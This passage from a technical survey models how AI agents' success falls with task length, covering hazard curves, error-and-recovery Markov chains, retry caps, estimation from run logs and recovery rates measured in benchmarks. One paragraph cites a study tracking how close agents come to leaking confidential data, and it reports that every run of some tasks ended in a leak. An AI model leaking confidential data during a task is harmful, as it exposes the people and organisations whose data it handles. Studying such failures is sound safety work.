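A sharp drop in success is therefore weak evidence that something new goes wrong beyond a certain length. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) reports narrow transitions from reliable success to collapse in three controlled environments, at a point that depends on the model. It contrasts them with the smooth decline that gradually accumulating errors should produce. But in the chain with a deadline, delays accumulate gradually and success still drops sharply. To rule out the deadline as the cause, an experimenter has to give the agent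 far more steps than it needs.

*SkillHorizon* sets its limits in proportion to the work, allowing each task as many tool calls as a reference solution used, plus half the number of calls in that solution that carried out business operations. Among runs in which an operation had failed, the extra calls raised full success from 13.6 to 70.8 per cent on the smallest tasks, but only from 5.3 to 27.4 per cent on the largest. A proportional allowance above the threshold should help long tasks most if a shortage of steps is the main problem. On the largest tasks, 54.0 per cent of failed final answers came from agents that had completed less than a quarter of their goals and still had over half of their calls left, compared with 2.4 per cent on the smallest.

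### Hazards that change along the way

Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the hazards at successive units. The chance of finishing n units is the product

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ).

Since 1 − x ≤ e^(−x), the product is at most e raised to minus the sum of the hazards. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) uses this inequality for a constant error rate ε, which gives the bound e^(−εN).

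The sum of the hazards therefore determines whether success levels off above zero. If the sum grows without limit, the chance of success goes to zero. *Part B Applied Probability* (University of Oxford, 2007) uses this step in a proof about infinitely recurring events. If the sum converges and no single hazard equals one, success levels off above zero, because at some point the remaining hazards add up to less than one half. At most half of the runs that reach that point then fail, however long the task.

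A random walk with positive drift and no upper limit on its buffer satisfies this condition, because the states that a longer task adds are safer than the earlier ones.

The next table compares four hazards, each chosen so that about 60 per cent of runs succeed at 100 units. The constant hazard is the one from the running example.

| Hazard at unit k | 10 units | 100 units | 200 units | 1,000 units | Shape |
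|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28/k² | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | plateau |
| 0.1/k | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.47 | power law |
| 0.0051 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.006 | exponential |
| 0.0001 × k | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.13 | practically 0 | faster than exponential |

If the hazard at step k is a/k, success falls roughly as n^(−a), where n is the task length. Each doubling of the length adds about the same amount to the summed hazard, so it removes about the same share of the successful runs, roughly 7 per cent when a = 0.1. The sum grows very slowly but without limit, so success still tends to zero. This hazard marks the dividing line because success levels off above zero if the sum stays finite.

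#### What could make the hazard fall

Success may stop falling exponentially because longer tasks contain few additional decisions that matter. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues this for text. In its model, errors occur mainly in "key tokens", whose correctness depends on distant context, so the chance of success is about (1 − e)^k for k key tokens with error rate e. If k grows with the logarithm of the length, success follows a power law. If k grows with the square root of the length, the length has to quadruple, rather than double, to square the chance of success. If k stops growing, success levels off.

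Arbuzov and colleagues did not fit these curves to data, and their main measurement, that about 9 per cent of tokens in natural text are key, does not support the curves. If that share stays the same in longer texts, k grows in proportion to length and success still falls exponentially, though about eleven times more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues would need evidence that the share shrinks as texts get longer.

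Differences between runs caused the falling hazard in the branch chain, and they can also make success fall as a power law of length. Suppose each run has a constant hazard, and these hazards are spread evenly between 0 and 0.02. The overall success rate is then 0.43 at 100 units and 0.05 at 1,000. If every run had the average hazard of 0.01, the rates would be 0.37 and 0.000045.

The choice of curve greatly affects forecasts. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) notes that METR's success curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task duration, so it falls more slowly than an exponential. If the odds of success are inversely proportional to duration, an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks succeeds on 9 per cent of ten-hour tasks. An exponential gives 0.1 per cent. The paper also re-examined four other studies often cited as evidence that success declines steeply with length,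 and found that each measured something other than the number of tokens, such as the size of the calculation. A curve can be compared with the chain only if its measure of length counts the opportunities for error.

#### What could make the hazard rise

Success keeps falling faster than exponentially only if the hazard keeps rising, which requires the chain's transition rates to get worse during the run. Hidden errors alone are not enough. In the three-state chain without recovery, the hazard rises as they build up, but it levels off at 0.03, the rate at which the agent makes them.

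Agents may recover from errors less often on longer tasks. The fall in recovery reported in *SkillHorizon* would nearly double the effective hazard on tasks about sixteen times larger. An agent that succeeded on 90 per cent of the small tasks would then succeed on 4 per cent of the large ones, compared with 19 per cent if the hazard stayed constant.

Falling accuracy within a run is weaker evidence of a rising hazard. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* infers one because accuracy per step dropped from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last. Persistent errors would also lower accuracy over a run, even if the agent made new ones at a constant rate.

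### Linear loss, linear cost and linear decline

People use "linear" for three largely unrelated results: a drop in success that looks linear on short tasks, resource use that grows in proportion to task length, and a success rate that actually falls linearly with length.

An exponential decline in success looks linear when hn, the hazard times the length, is small. At hn = 0.1, which is about 20 units in the running example, an exponential gives a success rate of 0.905 and a straight line gives 0.900. The gap between them would reach two standard errors after about 14,000 runs at that length. At hn = 0.5, the values are 0.607 and 0.500, and about 80 runs are enough.

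Better recovery makes it easier to mistake exponential decay for a straight line, because it lowers the failure rate h and so keeps more of a benchmark's tasks in the range where the two curves nearly agree. Extending the line to longer tasks underestimates success. The agent in the running example succeeds on 95 per cent of 10-unit tasks. A line from 100 per cent at length zero through that point reaches zero at about 200 units, where the agent succeeds 36 per cent of the time.

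A claim that a method "scales linearly" may refer only to its number of steps, which can grow linearly with length whether or not the success rate falls. The agent that can repair every error takes 1.15 steps per unit and always succeeds. The running example, with b = 0.05, takes 1.11 steps per unit in successful runs, but the share of successful runs falls exponentially with length.

For success to fall in a straight line to zero at length L, the hazard at unit k has to be 1/(L − k + 1). With L = 200, it is 0.005 at the first unit, 0.01 after 100 units and 1 at the last. This would happen if every run were certain to hit one fatal obstacle, equally likely to be at any of the 200 units. Few tasks work this way, so when success rates are all above 90 per cent and fall in a nearly straight line, they are far more likely to be the start of an exponential.

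### How many retries a long task needs

An agent with reliable checks and saved work can retry a failed unit, but designers usually cap the number of attempts. Suppose that each attempt fails with probability e, independently of the others, that the agent always notices, and that it gets at most m attempts per unit. It loses a unit for good with probability e^m, so its chance of finishing n units is

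(1 − e^m)^n.

With a fixed cap, this is still an exponential, with a hazard of e^m. To keep the chance of success at a target t, the cap has to grow with the task, to about

m = ln(n/ln(1/t))/ln(1/e).

With e = 0.03 and a target success probability of 0.9, the agent needs a cap of two attempts per unit for a task of 100 units, three for 1,000, four for 10,000 and five for a million. Raising the cap by one allows a task 33 times as long. The agent rarely uses the later attempts, so it averages about 1.03 attempts per unit whatever the cap.

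Voting, as in the Towers of Hanoi system of Meyerson and colleagues, takes more model calls because nothing indicates which moves are wrong, so the system has to collect several votes on every move. The total number of calls for n moves grows as n × ln n. The votes on one move can run in parallel, so the elapsed time grows only in proportion to n.

If the agent never notices some of its errors, its chance of success still falls exponentially with length, even if the retry cap is raised or grows with length. When one error in twenty goes unnoticed, each unit has at least a 0.0015 chance of failing, however many retries are allowed. The chance of success is then at most 0.22 over 1,000 units, and it drops below 0.9 beyond 70 units.

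The assumption that attempts are independent also looks too optimistic. In *SkillHorizon*, agents at the smallest workload corrected 84.4 per cent of failed goals within three checks. If every check had the same independent chance of success, they would have corrected 98.7 per cent within seven, but the measured figure is 87.9. At the largest workload, the same calculation gives 93.8 per cent, against a measured 73.0. The agent may be unable to achieve the remaining goals, or may have stopped trying, and allowing more attempts would help in neither case.

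### Conditions and curve shapes

| Condition | Success as tasks get longer | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| All four premises hold | exponential fall | linear in runs that succeed |
| No permanent failure, finished work kept | stays at 1 | linear, 1.15 steps per unit in the example |
| No permanent failure, restart from nothing | stays at 1 | exponential |
| No permanent failure, limit below 1.15 steps per unit | drops to 0 | up to the limit |
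| No permanent failure, limit above 1.15 steps per unit | approaches 1 | linear |
| Unlimited buffer, positive drift | plateau | linear in runs that succeed |
| Hazards with a finite sum | plateau | linear in runs that succeed |
| Hazard of a/k | power law | linear in runs that succeed |
| Hazard that keeps rising | faster than exponential | depends on how repair times change |
| Independent retries, fixed cap | slower exponential | linear |
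| Independent retries, cap growing as ln n | constant | linear, or n × ln n with votes on every unit |
| Some errors never noticed | exponential fall, whatever the cap | linear |

The step limit is the easiest condition for an engineer to change. It has to exceed the average number of steps per unit, including repairs, and short tasks need a proportionally larger margin. In the example, a limit 4 per cent above the average is more than enough for 10,000 units but leaves over a quarter of 100-unit runs unfinished. Retry caps are also easy to raise, as long as the retries differ enough from the first attempt.

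Snapshots and sandboxes can remove permanent failure for files and databases that the engineer controls, but if any direct failure rate u remains, success again falls exponentially with run length.

Noticing errors is harder, because the agent often lacks the information that would reveal them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* uses a separate verifier, trained to find the step at which a run went wrong. The paper's evidence covers three domains. The share of errors the verifier misses still sets a lower limit on the hazard.

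Whether finished work builds up a buffer depends mostly on the task, but whether the hazard falls depends partly on the agent's design. For example, a coding agent that adds tests with every function makes later changes less likely to silently break earlier work. But success plateaus only if the hazard falls faster than 1/k, so the hazard per unit at unit 1,000 would have to be less than a tenth of the hazard at unit 100.

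## Estimating error and recovery rates from trajectory logs

An analyst has to use logs to estimate q, r and b for a real agent and to check whether they stay fixed during a run. The analyst chooses the states, assigns every step of every run to one of them, counts the moves between states and turns the counts into rates. The rates need uncertainty intervals. The chain also needs a test of fit, because the calculation produces rates even for runs that no Markov chain describes.

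### Counting transitions

Suppose that in a set of labelled runs the agents began 1,000 steps on track and 100 steps in error. They made an error on 30 of the on-track steps. Of the 100 steps in error, 25 ended in recovery, 5 in permanent failure and 70 with the error still there. In the three-state chain, the probability of these counts is proportional to

q^30 × (1 − q)^970 × r^25 × b^5 × (1 − r − b)^70,

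which is largest at q = 30/1,000 = 0.03, r = 25/100 = 0.25 and b = 5/100 = 0.05. These are the rates of the running example, and the coverage c is 25/30, or 0.83.

The 95 per cent Wilson interval for c is 0.66 to 0.93. Even if q is exactly 0.03, the half-life could therefore be anywhere from 67 to 306 work units (about 70 to 320 with the approximation 0.69/h).

The interval is wide because the log contains only five failures. The effective hazard is q(1 − c) = 30/1,000 × 5/30 = 5/1,000, so the number of errors cancels out. A log four times as long, with 20 failures, would narrow the interval to 92–203 units. Labelling the repaired errors shows whether the agent needs fewer errors or better repairs, but it barely narrows the interval for the half-life.

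Wilson's method also assumes that the 30 errors are independent, which is doubtful if several come from the same task. Suppose six tasks produced five errors each, and the outcomes of errors on the same task have a correlation of 0.5. The log then holds about as much information as ten independent errors, and the half-life could be anywhere from 47 to about 530 units. The usual remedy is a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data with replacement and recalculates the estimate. It has to resample whole tasks, not single steps. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring agents on reasoning tasks, resamples whole problems for its own statistics.

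### Runs that stop early

Many runs reach a step limit before their outcome is known. Statisticians call such runs censored. If the agent was on track at the limit, its steps add to the on-track count. An agent that was in error is harder to count. For example, of 30 errors, agents might repair 20, 4 might become permanent, and the step limit might cut off the other 6.

| Treatment of the 6 unresolved errors | Coverage c | Half-life in work units |
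|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.83 | 135 |
| Count them as failures | 0.67 | 68 |
| Count them as repairs | 0.87 | 168 |

Leaving out unresolved errors is right if the rates are constant, because an unresolved error then has the same chance of recovery as a new one. But agents stuck in a loop are the most likely to reach the limit and are less likely to recover, so the second row is probably closer to the truth for them.

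An analyst who only needs the chance of surviving to a given step can use the Kaplan–Meier method, which includes each censored run until it stops. Suppose 10 of 100 runs fail by step 50, another 40 stop at step 50 without failing, and 10 of the remaining 50 fail by step 100. The estimated chance of surviving 100 steps is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. Counting the 40 stopped runs as survivors would give 0.80, and discarding them would give 0.67.

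*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this method to agents that could end an episode at any of 20 steps by making a claim, and treats agents that never did so as censored at step 20. It also fits the hazard by logistic regression, with one data row per agent per step and a separate coefficient for each step number, so the hazard can take any shape. The same regression on agent failures would show whether the hazard is constant, if enough runs reach the later steps.

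### Labelling steps as errors

Estimating the rates in the three-state chain requires judging whether the work is sound at each step. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* counts a step as an error if the agent commits to a decision that is wrong given the evidence it had and that leads away from any path to a solution. The chain's error state also covers unsound work that isn't the agent's fault. For example, if a tool returns a plausible but wrong number and the agent uses it in good faith, the run is in the error state even though the step isn't an error under the paper's rule. An analyst who used this rule would therefore underestimate q for agents with unreliable tools.

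People agree more often about whether a run contains an error than about where the error begins. In a pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of written solutions to physics questions, pairs of annotators agreed in 86 per cent of cases on whether a solution contained an error. They agreed on the exact step in 43 per cent of cases, and to within one step in 64 per cent.

Disagreement about the exact step at which an error occurs affects some estimates much more than others. If the annotator in the worked example notices every error but marks it one step late, 30 steps move from "in error" to "on track". The error rate (now 30/1,030, or 0.029) and c hardly change, but r rises from 0.25 to 0.36 and b from 0.05 to 0.07. Overlooking repaired errors lowers q and c. It hardly changes the effective hazard, and neither does leaving out harmless errors.

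Error labels may well be placed later than the errors themselves. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) checked labels by restarting the agent from different steps of a recorded run and measuring how often it then succeeded. A human annotator and several language models mostly marked steps where the agent's chance of success had already fallen or did not change. Restarting the agent doesn't require deciding what counts as an error, but it takes many extra runs and an environment that can return to an earlier state.

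Reported agreement between annotators can overstate how much they agree. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had three people mark the decisive error in each failed run. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.91 on customer-service tasks and 0.67 on coding tasks. But the coding figure leaves out the 24 runs, out of 110, in which no two annotators chose the same step. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of 1,794 coding runs, two human annotators reached a kappa of 0.78 to 0.94, but they reviewed a draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which probably brought their answers closer together. When *ReCast* (2026) asked three language models for the root cause of each of 1,496 failed runs, all three agreed on 766.

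These labels, like Wang and colleagues' records of 95 failed runs, cover only errors that led to failure, so they can't be used to estimate the recovery rate r.

### Scoring against a fixed path

Many benchmarks avoid human judgement by comparing each of the agent's actions with one correct sequence. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, found that this scoring method can determine the recovery rate before any agent runs. They gave five open-weight models tasks of up to eight tool calls. Each tool transformed a number using constants hidden from the model, and whether the result was odd or even determined which tool to call next.

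After calling the wrong tool, the model has a wrong number, and without the constants it cannot work out the right one. Every later call therefore differs from the correct sequence, even if it is sensible. None of the 869 calls that models made after an error matched the sequence. In 580 of these cases, the model made a next call that could have returned to the sequence, but none did. Chance alone would have produced about 0.006 returns. Noorain and colleagues point out that a model that corrects itself 20 per cent of the time and one that never does would both show zero matches and zero returns.

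They then fitted a three-state Markov model to these data anyway. Its severity parameter, the share of accuracy a model loses after making an error, is exactly 1 under this scoring. The fit returned 0.92 in one case and 0.73 in another, and both intervals excluded 1. The usual diagnostics showed no problem because they check whether the fitting algorithm has explored all plausible values, not whether the data constrain the parameter. The prior put severity around 0.5, which pulled the estimates down.

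To remedy this, Noorain and colleagues used conditional-on-state scoring, which counts a call as correct if it follows properly from the number the model actually has. They applied it to saved replies, so it required no new model calls. For the two models with enough data, severity fell from 1 to 0.15 (89 per cent interval 0.02 to 0.27) and 0.32 (0.07 to 0.50), so most of the apparent damage had come from the original scoring.

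Conditional scoring doesn't measure recovery. A model can process a wrong number correctly, but its run stays in the error state and will end with a wrong answer. Estimating the recovery rate r requires tasks that let the agent go back and repair the mistake, and a score that depends on the state of the work rather than on the path. Noorain and colleagues report no recovery rate. Their test of competence was also easy, since a correct argument only had to repeat a number shown one turn earlier. They leave open how far their result applies to ordinary tasks, where an agent can often look up the right value again.

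The experiment does offer a clean way to measure q, because it also ran the models with a correct history before each call, so earlier mistakes could not affect the result. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.70 on tasks with one call to 0.54 on tasks with eight, although only 23 tasks were that long. If this result holds, q rises with task length even without earlier errors. Qwen3.6-27B made no errors in 298 calls when it worked from its own history, which puts its q below about 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. Its recovery rate is undefined, not zero, because it made no errors to recover from.

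### TraceToChain

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* automates the procedure with a program called TraceToChain. It turns each step into a list of numbers, either from recorded properties (the type of tool, an error code, whether the step is a retry) or from a language model's numerical encoding of the agent's reasoning. It then groups similar steps by Ward's method, which starts with every step as its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger least increases the spread within groups. It chooses the number of groups using the silhouette score, which compares each step's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. The groups become the transient states, and success and failure are the absorbing states.

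In the paper's examples, the states are activities such as "plan", "tool call" and "retry". An agent planning from a false belief is in the same state as one planning correctly, so such a chain has no recovery rate in the sense of r. It can be used to predict success within a step limit, but not to estimate how often the agent repairs its mistakes.

TraceToChain adds one to the count of every possible move before estimating probabilities, so that a move missing from the log doesn't get a probability of zero. This can noticeably change the estimates when failures are rare. With the counts of the worked example and four possible destinations for each row, the chain would have a direct failure rate u of 1/1,004, although the log contains no direct failure. That alone would shorten the half-life by about a sixth.

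The program calculates intervals either from the counts in each row or by resampling whole runs. In the paper's examples, the two methods gave similar intervals, with a median width of about 0.11 for a single transition probability. For comparison, the 1,000 on-track steps in the worked example give q an interval 0.02 wide.

#### Two tests of fit

The order test checks whether the next state depends on the previous state as well as the present one. It compares first-order and second-order chains using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which improves as a model makes the data more probable and worsens with each free parameter. With five transient states, a first-order chain has 30 free probabilities and a second-order chain has 150, so the second-order chain has the better AIC only if it raises the logarithm of the data's probability by more than 120.

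The first-passage test compares the number of steps the chain predicts for successful runs with the number they took. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. TraceToChain accepts a chain only if it passes both tests. If the chain fails either, the analyst can describe the steps differently or use a richer model instead of splitting the logs.

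In simulations, the order test and the first-passage test both accepted the first-order model for all 30 sets of runs generated by a first-order chain. In 15 further sets, the next state depended partly on the state before the current one. The order test rejected the first-order model for all of these, while the first-passage test rejected it for none. Chains with quite different transition rules can have almost the same finishing or failure times, so a good match in these times is weak evidence that the Markov property holds.

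For each of seven agent designs, the paper also used TraceToChain to fit a chain to 200 runs and compared the chain's predictions with another 200. The predicted success curves were at most 0.053 from the measured ones, about the gap that chance would produce with 200 test runs. But all of these runs were synthetic, generated from absorbing Markov chains with noise added to the recorded features and about 5 per cent of the runs cut off early. The test shows that TraceToChain can recover a Markov chain when there is one, but provides no evidence that real agents behave like one. The published summaries on which the designs were based don't include the step-by-step data needed for a test on real runs.

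### Memory in real logs

Tests of Markov order on real logs show some memory beyond the last activity. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) predicted an agent's next activity in public collections of runs, using its last activity as the state. Averaged over five collections, the prediction error was 2.44 bits when they used only how common each activity was, 0.93 bits when they also used the last activity, and about 0.73 bits with a longer history. Knowing the last activity therefore gave nearly nine tenths of the improvement they got with the longer history.

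In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) classified the steps of 357 runs by how close the agent had come to leaking confidential data. A statistical test clearly rejected the first-order chain, which predicted the next risk level correctly in 75.3 per cent of cases, compared with 81.6 per cent for a second-order chain and 83.6 per cent for a third-order one.

Pooling different kinds of task produces the same pattern, so these results don't show that the agents themselves have memory. Suppose half of the errors in a log come from easy tasks, where the agent recovers with probability 0.45 per step, and half from hard ones, where r is 0.05. In both, b is 0.05 and the Markov property holds exactly. At the first step after an error, the agents recover with average probability 0.25. Most errors on easy tasks are soon repaired or become permanent, so those still unresolved are mainly from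 hard tasks, and the recovery rate over all later steps is only 0.09. An order test with enough data would select the second-order chain, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that agents become less able to recover the longer an error lasts.

Pooling easy and hard tasks also distorts forecasts. With q = 0.03 and 400 work units, a chain that uses this log's average coverage of 0.7 predicts a success rate of 0.025, but an equal mix of easy and hard tasks would have a success rate of 0.15.

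A chain fitted to pooled data can rank risk levels in the wrong order. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's pooled runs, an agent at the second-lowest level of risk had a 46 per cent chance of a leak within five steps, while an agent at the level just below a leak had only a 29.5 per cent chance. Within each type of task, higher levels were more dangerous. Pooling reversed the order because agents at the lower level were mostly writing to people outside the company or doing research, and every run of those tasks ended in a leak. Predictions can also match pooled data by accident. In *APIFlow-Bench*, multiplying the success rates for separate subtasks predicted the result for chains of two almost exactly (84.3 against 84.4 per cent), but only because large errors for individual test environments cancelled out.

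An analyst can look for hidden differences by running each task several times, as Rabanser and colleagues do to score consistency. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends comparing how often all runs of a task succeed with the rate expected if the runs were independent. Steps within runs can be checked in a similar way. In *Capable but Unreliable*, one departure from the usual path tended to lead to another, even when the comparison was limited to runs of the same model on the same task. Task difficulty can't explain that result, so at least some of the memory is real. Success curves from many different tasks can't separate memory from task difficulty, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues.

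A simpler check is to square the one-step transition matrix and compare the result with the two-step transitions observed in the runs. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) does this for sequences of internal states in reasoning models, and finds that first-order chains describe most of them adequately. The check is not very sensitive to pooling. In the mixed log above, the chance that an error lasts two more steps is about 0.72, and the squared matrix gives 0.69. The check also can't be used to identify the cause of a mismatch. *Unsupervised identification of rat behavioral motifs across timescales* (2017) found a mismatch in sequences of rat movements, although the duration of each movement looked memoryless, and considers transition rules that change over time as a possible cause.

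### How long errors last

In the three-state chain, the time an agent spends in the error state has a geometric distribution, because its chance of leaving is the same at every step. A semi-Markov model allows other distributions. As *Hidden Semi-Markov Models for Fully Functional Time Series* (2026) defines it, one set of probabilities determines which state comes next, and a separate distribution for each state determines how long the process stays in that state. The Markov chain is the special case in which all of these distributions are geometric.

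The 30 errors in the worked example lasted 100 steps in total. If 29 of them lasted one step and the other lasted 71, the counts, and therefore r, b and c, would be the same, even though the fitted chain makes a 71-step error practically impossible. Without a step limit, this poor fit does not affect the forecast of success, because the renewal argument uses only q and c. With a limit, it does affect the forecast, because the fitted chain spreads the delay over all the errors, while in the real runs a single error would use up most of a 120-step limit.

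Two quick checks of whether error durations are geometric need only the list of durations. The first is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, which is 0.84 for geometric times with a mean of 3.3 steps and 3.8 for the list with the 71-step error. *BEAGLE* (2026) made this comparison for students solving problems. When weaker students were carrying out a plan, the value was 1.35, against about 0.95 for a geometric distribution, because they either finished quickly or got stuck. The second check models the chance of leaving a state as a logistic function of the time already spent in it, as *Two-resolution state modelling of intermittent online gambling activity* (2026) does for spells of gambling. A slope of zero means that the times are geometric, and a negative slope would mean that an agent's old errors are harder to leave than new ones. The mixed log of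 easy and hard tasks would also produce a negative slope, so it is best to run this check separately for each task.

### Errors that don't show in the log

Steps that follow an unnoticed error look sound in the log. A hidden Markov model treats the true state as unobserved and assumes that each state produces visible signs with certain probabilities. Suppose a checker flags 59 per cent of steps in error and 27 per cent of sound steps, the rates at which agents in Kraishan's experiment treated wrong and correct tool results as problems. An analyst who took every flag as an error would estimate q at 0.29 and r at 0.68 for the agent in the running example, whose true rates are 0.03 and 0.25.

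The hidden Markov model avoids this by combining the flags with the transition rates. In the long run, 9.2 per cent of the surviving runs are in error, so a single flag raises the chance of an error to only 18 per cent. If the next step is also flagged, the chance rises to 28 per cent. Because real errors tend to last several steps while false alarms are scattered, the model can estimate the transition rates and the checker's accuracy at the same time.

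Fitting a hidden Markov model takes a lot of data, and a model that reproduces the observations well can still have the wrong transition probabilities. *The Statistical Geometry of Latent Recovery in Hidden Markov Models* (2026) simulated runs of six steps from a model with three hidden states. Models fitted with four or five states reproduced the observations well, but some of their transition probabilities were still far from the true ones after 2,048 runs. Analysts usually choose the number of states by comparing AIC or a similar score, as *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026) recommends for records of how people solve test questions. This guards against adding too many states but doesn't guarantee that one of them corresponds to being in error.

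Experimenters can get some of the missing information by planting known errors at known steps. They can then directly measure the share of planted errors that the checker flags and how long the agent takes to notice them. This leaves fewer quantities to estimate from ordinary logs, though planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than the ones agents make themselves.

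## How agents recover from their errors in practice

The ReInBench dataset covers successful agent runs as well as failed ones, unlike most collections of runs with labelled errors. To build it, Duan and colleagues marked the errors in 1,259 recorded runs by agents working in desktop applications or on websites, including errors the agents repaired. Two language models drafted the labels separately, and three researchers then checked every one. Agents repaired 725 of the 1,403 errors without outside help.

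### Recovery rates in recorded runs

| Model | Tasks | Runs | Errors per run | Share of errors repaired | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | desktop | 304 | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | desktop | 339 | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | desktop | 343 | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | web | 273 | 0.74 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

On desktop tasks, the three models together repaired 54.8 per cent of their errors. If every unrepaired error were fatal, this coverage would make the half-life 2.2 times as long as without recovery, and the coverage on the web tasks would make it 1.5 times as long. The running example (q = 0.03, r = 0.25, b = 0.05) has a coverage of 83 per cent, which none of the four models reaches.

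The last column is a per-run version of the effective hazard q(1 − c). It is three times lower for Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the newer model makes about half as many errors and leaves 34 per cent of them unrepaired, compared with 54 per cent for the older one. The drop in errors contributed slightly more than the improvement in repair. Kimi K2.5 repairs a smaller share of its errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but makes fewer, so it leaves about as many unrepaired. These comparisons don't depend much on which tasks each model attempted, since all three worked on nearly the same 358. On the tasks where all three made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still 20.6 percentage points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

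GPT-5's low figure is harder to interpret because the model worked on different tasks and the records of its runs contain no screenshots. Duan and colleagues counted an error as repaired only if the record contained evidence of the repair, so they may have missed some repairs on the web tasks.

For coding agents, the best source is *Failure as a Process*. It covers 1,794 runs of seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each in three agent programs, on 89 command-line tasks. Of the 610 successful runs, 71 per cent contained at least one error that the agent repaired. All 1,184 failed runs contained a decisive error. So about 1,620 runs contained an error, and 27 per cent of them succeeded. The coverage per error could be much higher than this rate per run, because one unrepaired error can make a run fail even if the agent repaired several others.

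### Testing a constant recovery rate

In ReInBench, the repaired errors lasted a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the longest lasted 78 and 48 steps respectively. In the running example, an agent leaves the error state with probability 0.30 per step, so 51 per cent of errors end within two steps and the median is also two. At that rate, only about one error in 850 billion would last 78 steps or more.

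Choosing a different constant rate doesn't make such a long error plausible. The lowest rate that still gives a median of two steps is 0.29, and at that rate the probability of an error lasting so long is one in 390 billion. Duan and colleagues timed 600 repairs on desktop tasks, so the chance of seeing even one that long was about one in 650 million. They also timed 66 repairs on web tasks, one of which took 48 steps, and the same calculation gives a chance of about one in 800 for that repair.

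These figures rule out a single constant rate for all errors, but not a Markov chain. Suppose that nine in ten repaired errors have a 0.40 probability of ending at each step and the rest have a 0.05 probability. The median would still be two steps, and 600 repairs would include about one that took 78 steps or more. A chain with two error states, one for quick repairs and one for slow ones, could therefore produce both the median and the long tail.

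Errors also differ from the start in how likely the agent is to repair them. Duan and colleagues trained a program to predict from the five steps up to and including an error whether the agent would repair it. The program was right for about 75 per cent of 238 test errors, compared with 61 per cent for always predicting a repair. If "in error" were a single state with one recovery rate, those five steps would not help predict repair.

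#### Noticing and repairing

When agents visibly recognised an error that they later repaired, they usually recognised it about one step after making it. The time from recognition to repair varied much more, although on desktop tasks agents repaired 73.3 per cent of these errors within two steps of recognising them. In the chain with hidden and noticed errors, this would mean that v is high and that w is lower and varies between errors.

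But errors that agents repair are probably easier to notice than others. Hu and colleagues studied 619 failed runs by six computer-use agents and measured how many steps passed before the decisive error became evident in the record. The median was 17, and in 361 runs the first evidence appeared only at the final step. A value of v estimated from repaired errors would therefore be much too high for the errors that end runs.

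*Failure as a Process* provides data for testing whether the damage rate b is also constant. For each failed run, annotators marked the decisive error and the step after which the agent never got back on course. In 39.1 per cent of runs, these were the same step. In 43.9 per cent, recovery remained possible for at least three steps, and in 20 per cent for more than ten. If the chance of losing the run had been constant after the first step, recovery would have remained possible for more than ten steps in only about 12 per cent of runs. The risk therefore seems to fall as an error gets older. This would happen if some errors do damage quickly and others slowly.

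The true share of direct failures, which count towards u, is probably lower than 39.1 per cent. The annotators judged with hindsight that recovery was no longer possible in these cases, but the agent might have recovered in another attempt.

#### The age of an error

Hu and colleagues used their benchmark to test directly whether older errors are harder to repair. They replayed each failed run to a point between 0 and 25 steps after the error, then let the same model continue for up to 100 steps. The model saw the run's history but received no warning that anything was wrong. The table gives the share of tasks the model completed in at least one of three attempts.

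| Model | 0 steps after the error | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 20.1% | 24.3% | 20.9% | 20.1% | 25.5% | 18.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 11.6% | 8.6% | 7.4% | 11.8% | 23.1% | 9.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 5.3% | 7.7% | 0% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 6.4% | 6.1% | 4.4% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 2.3% |

In the three-state chain, the age of an error doesn't affect the agent's chances. The results for GPT 5.5 fit this, but those for EvoCUA-32B, a smaller open model, fell by almost two thirds. The figures for the other two models fluctuate, perhaps because they rest on few cases. For example, Claude Opus 4.8's three positive figures would fit one success each in 22, 19 and 13 cases. The columns also cover different sets of errors, because the number of cases across all six agents falls from 602 at the first point to 231 at the last.

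All of these percentages are far below the 54.8 per cent in ReInBench, partly because Hu and colleagues included only errors that the agent had already failed to repair once, and required it to complete the whole task. In ReInBench, the agent only had to repair the error.

### Models without an error state

*Recoverability Has a Law* (Vuddanti and Chittiprolu, 2026) describes recovery without dividing runs into "on track" and "in error". It defines Expected Recovery Regret (ERR) as the loss an agent incurs beyond that of the best possible recovery strategy facing the same tool faults. The loss at each step is a penalty for the tokens used, plus 1 if a tool failure remains unresolved, and each step counts for 10 per cent less than the one before.

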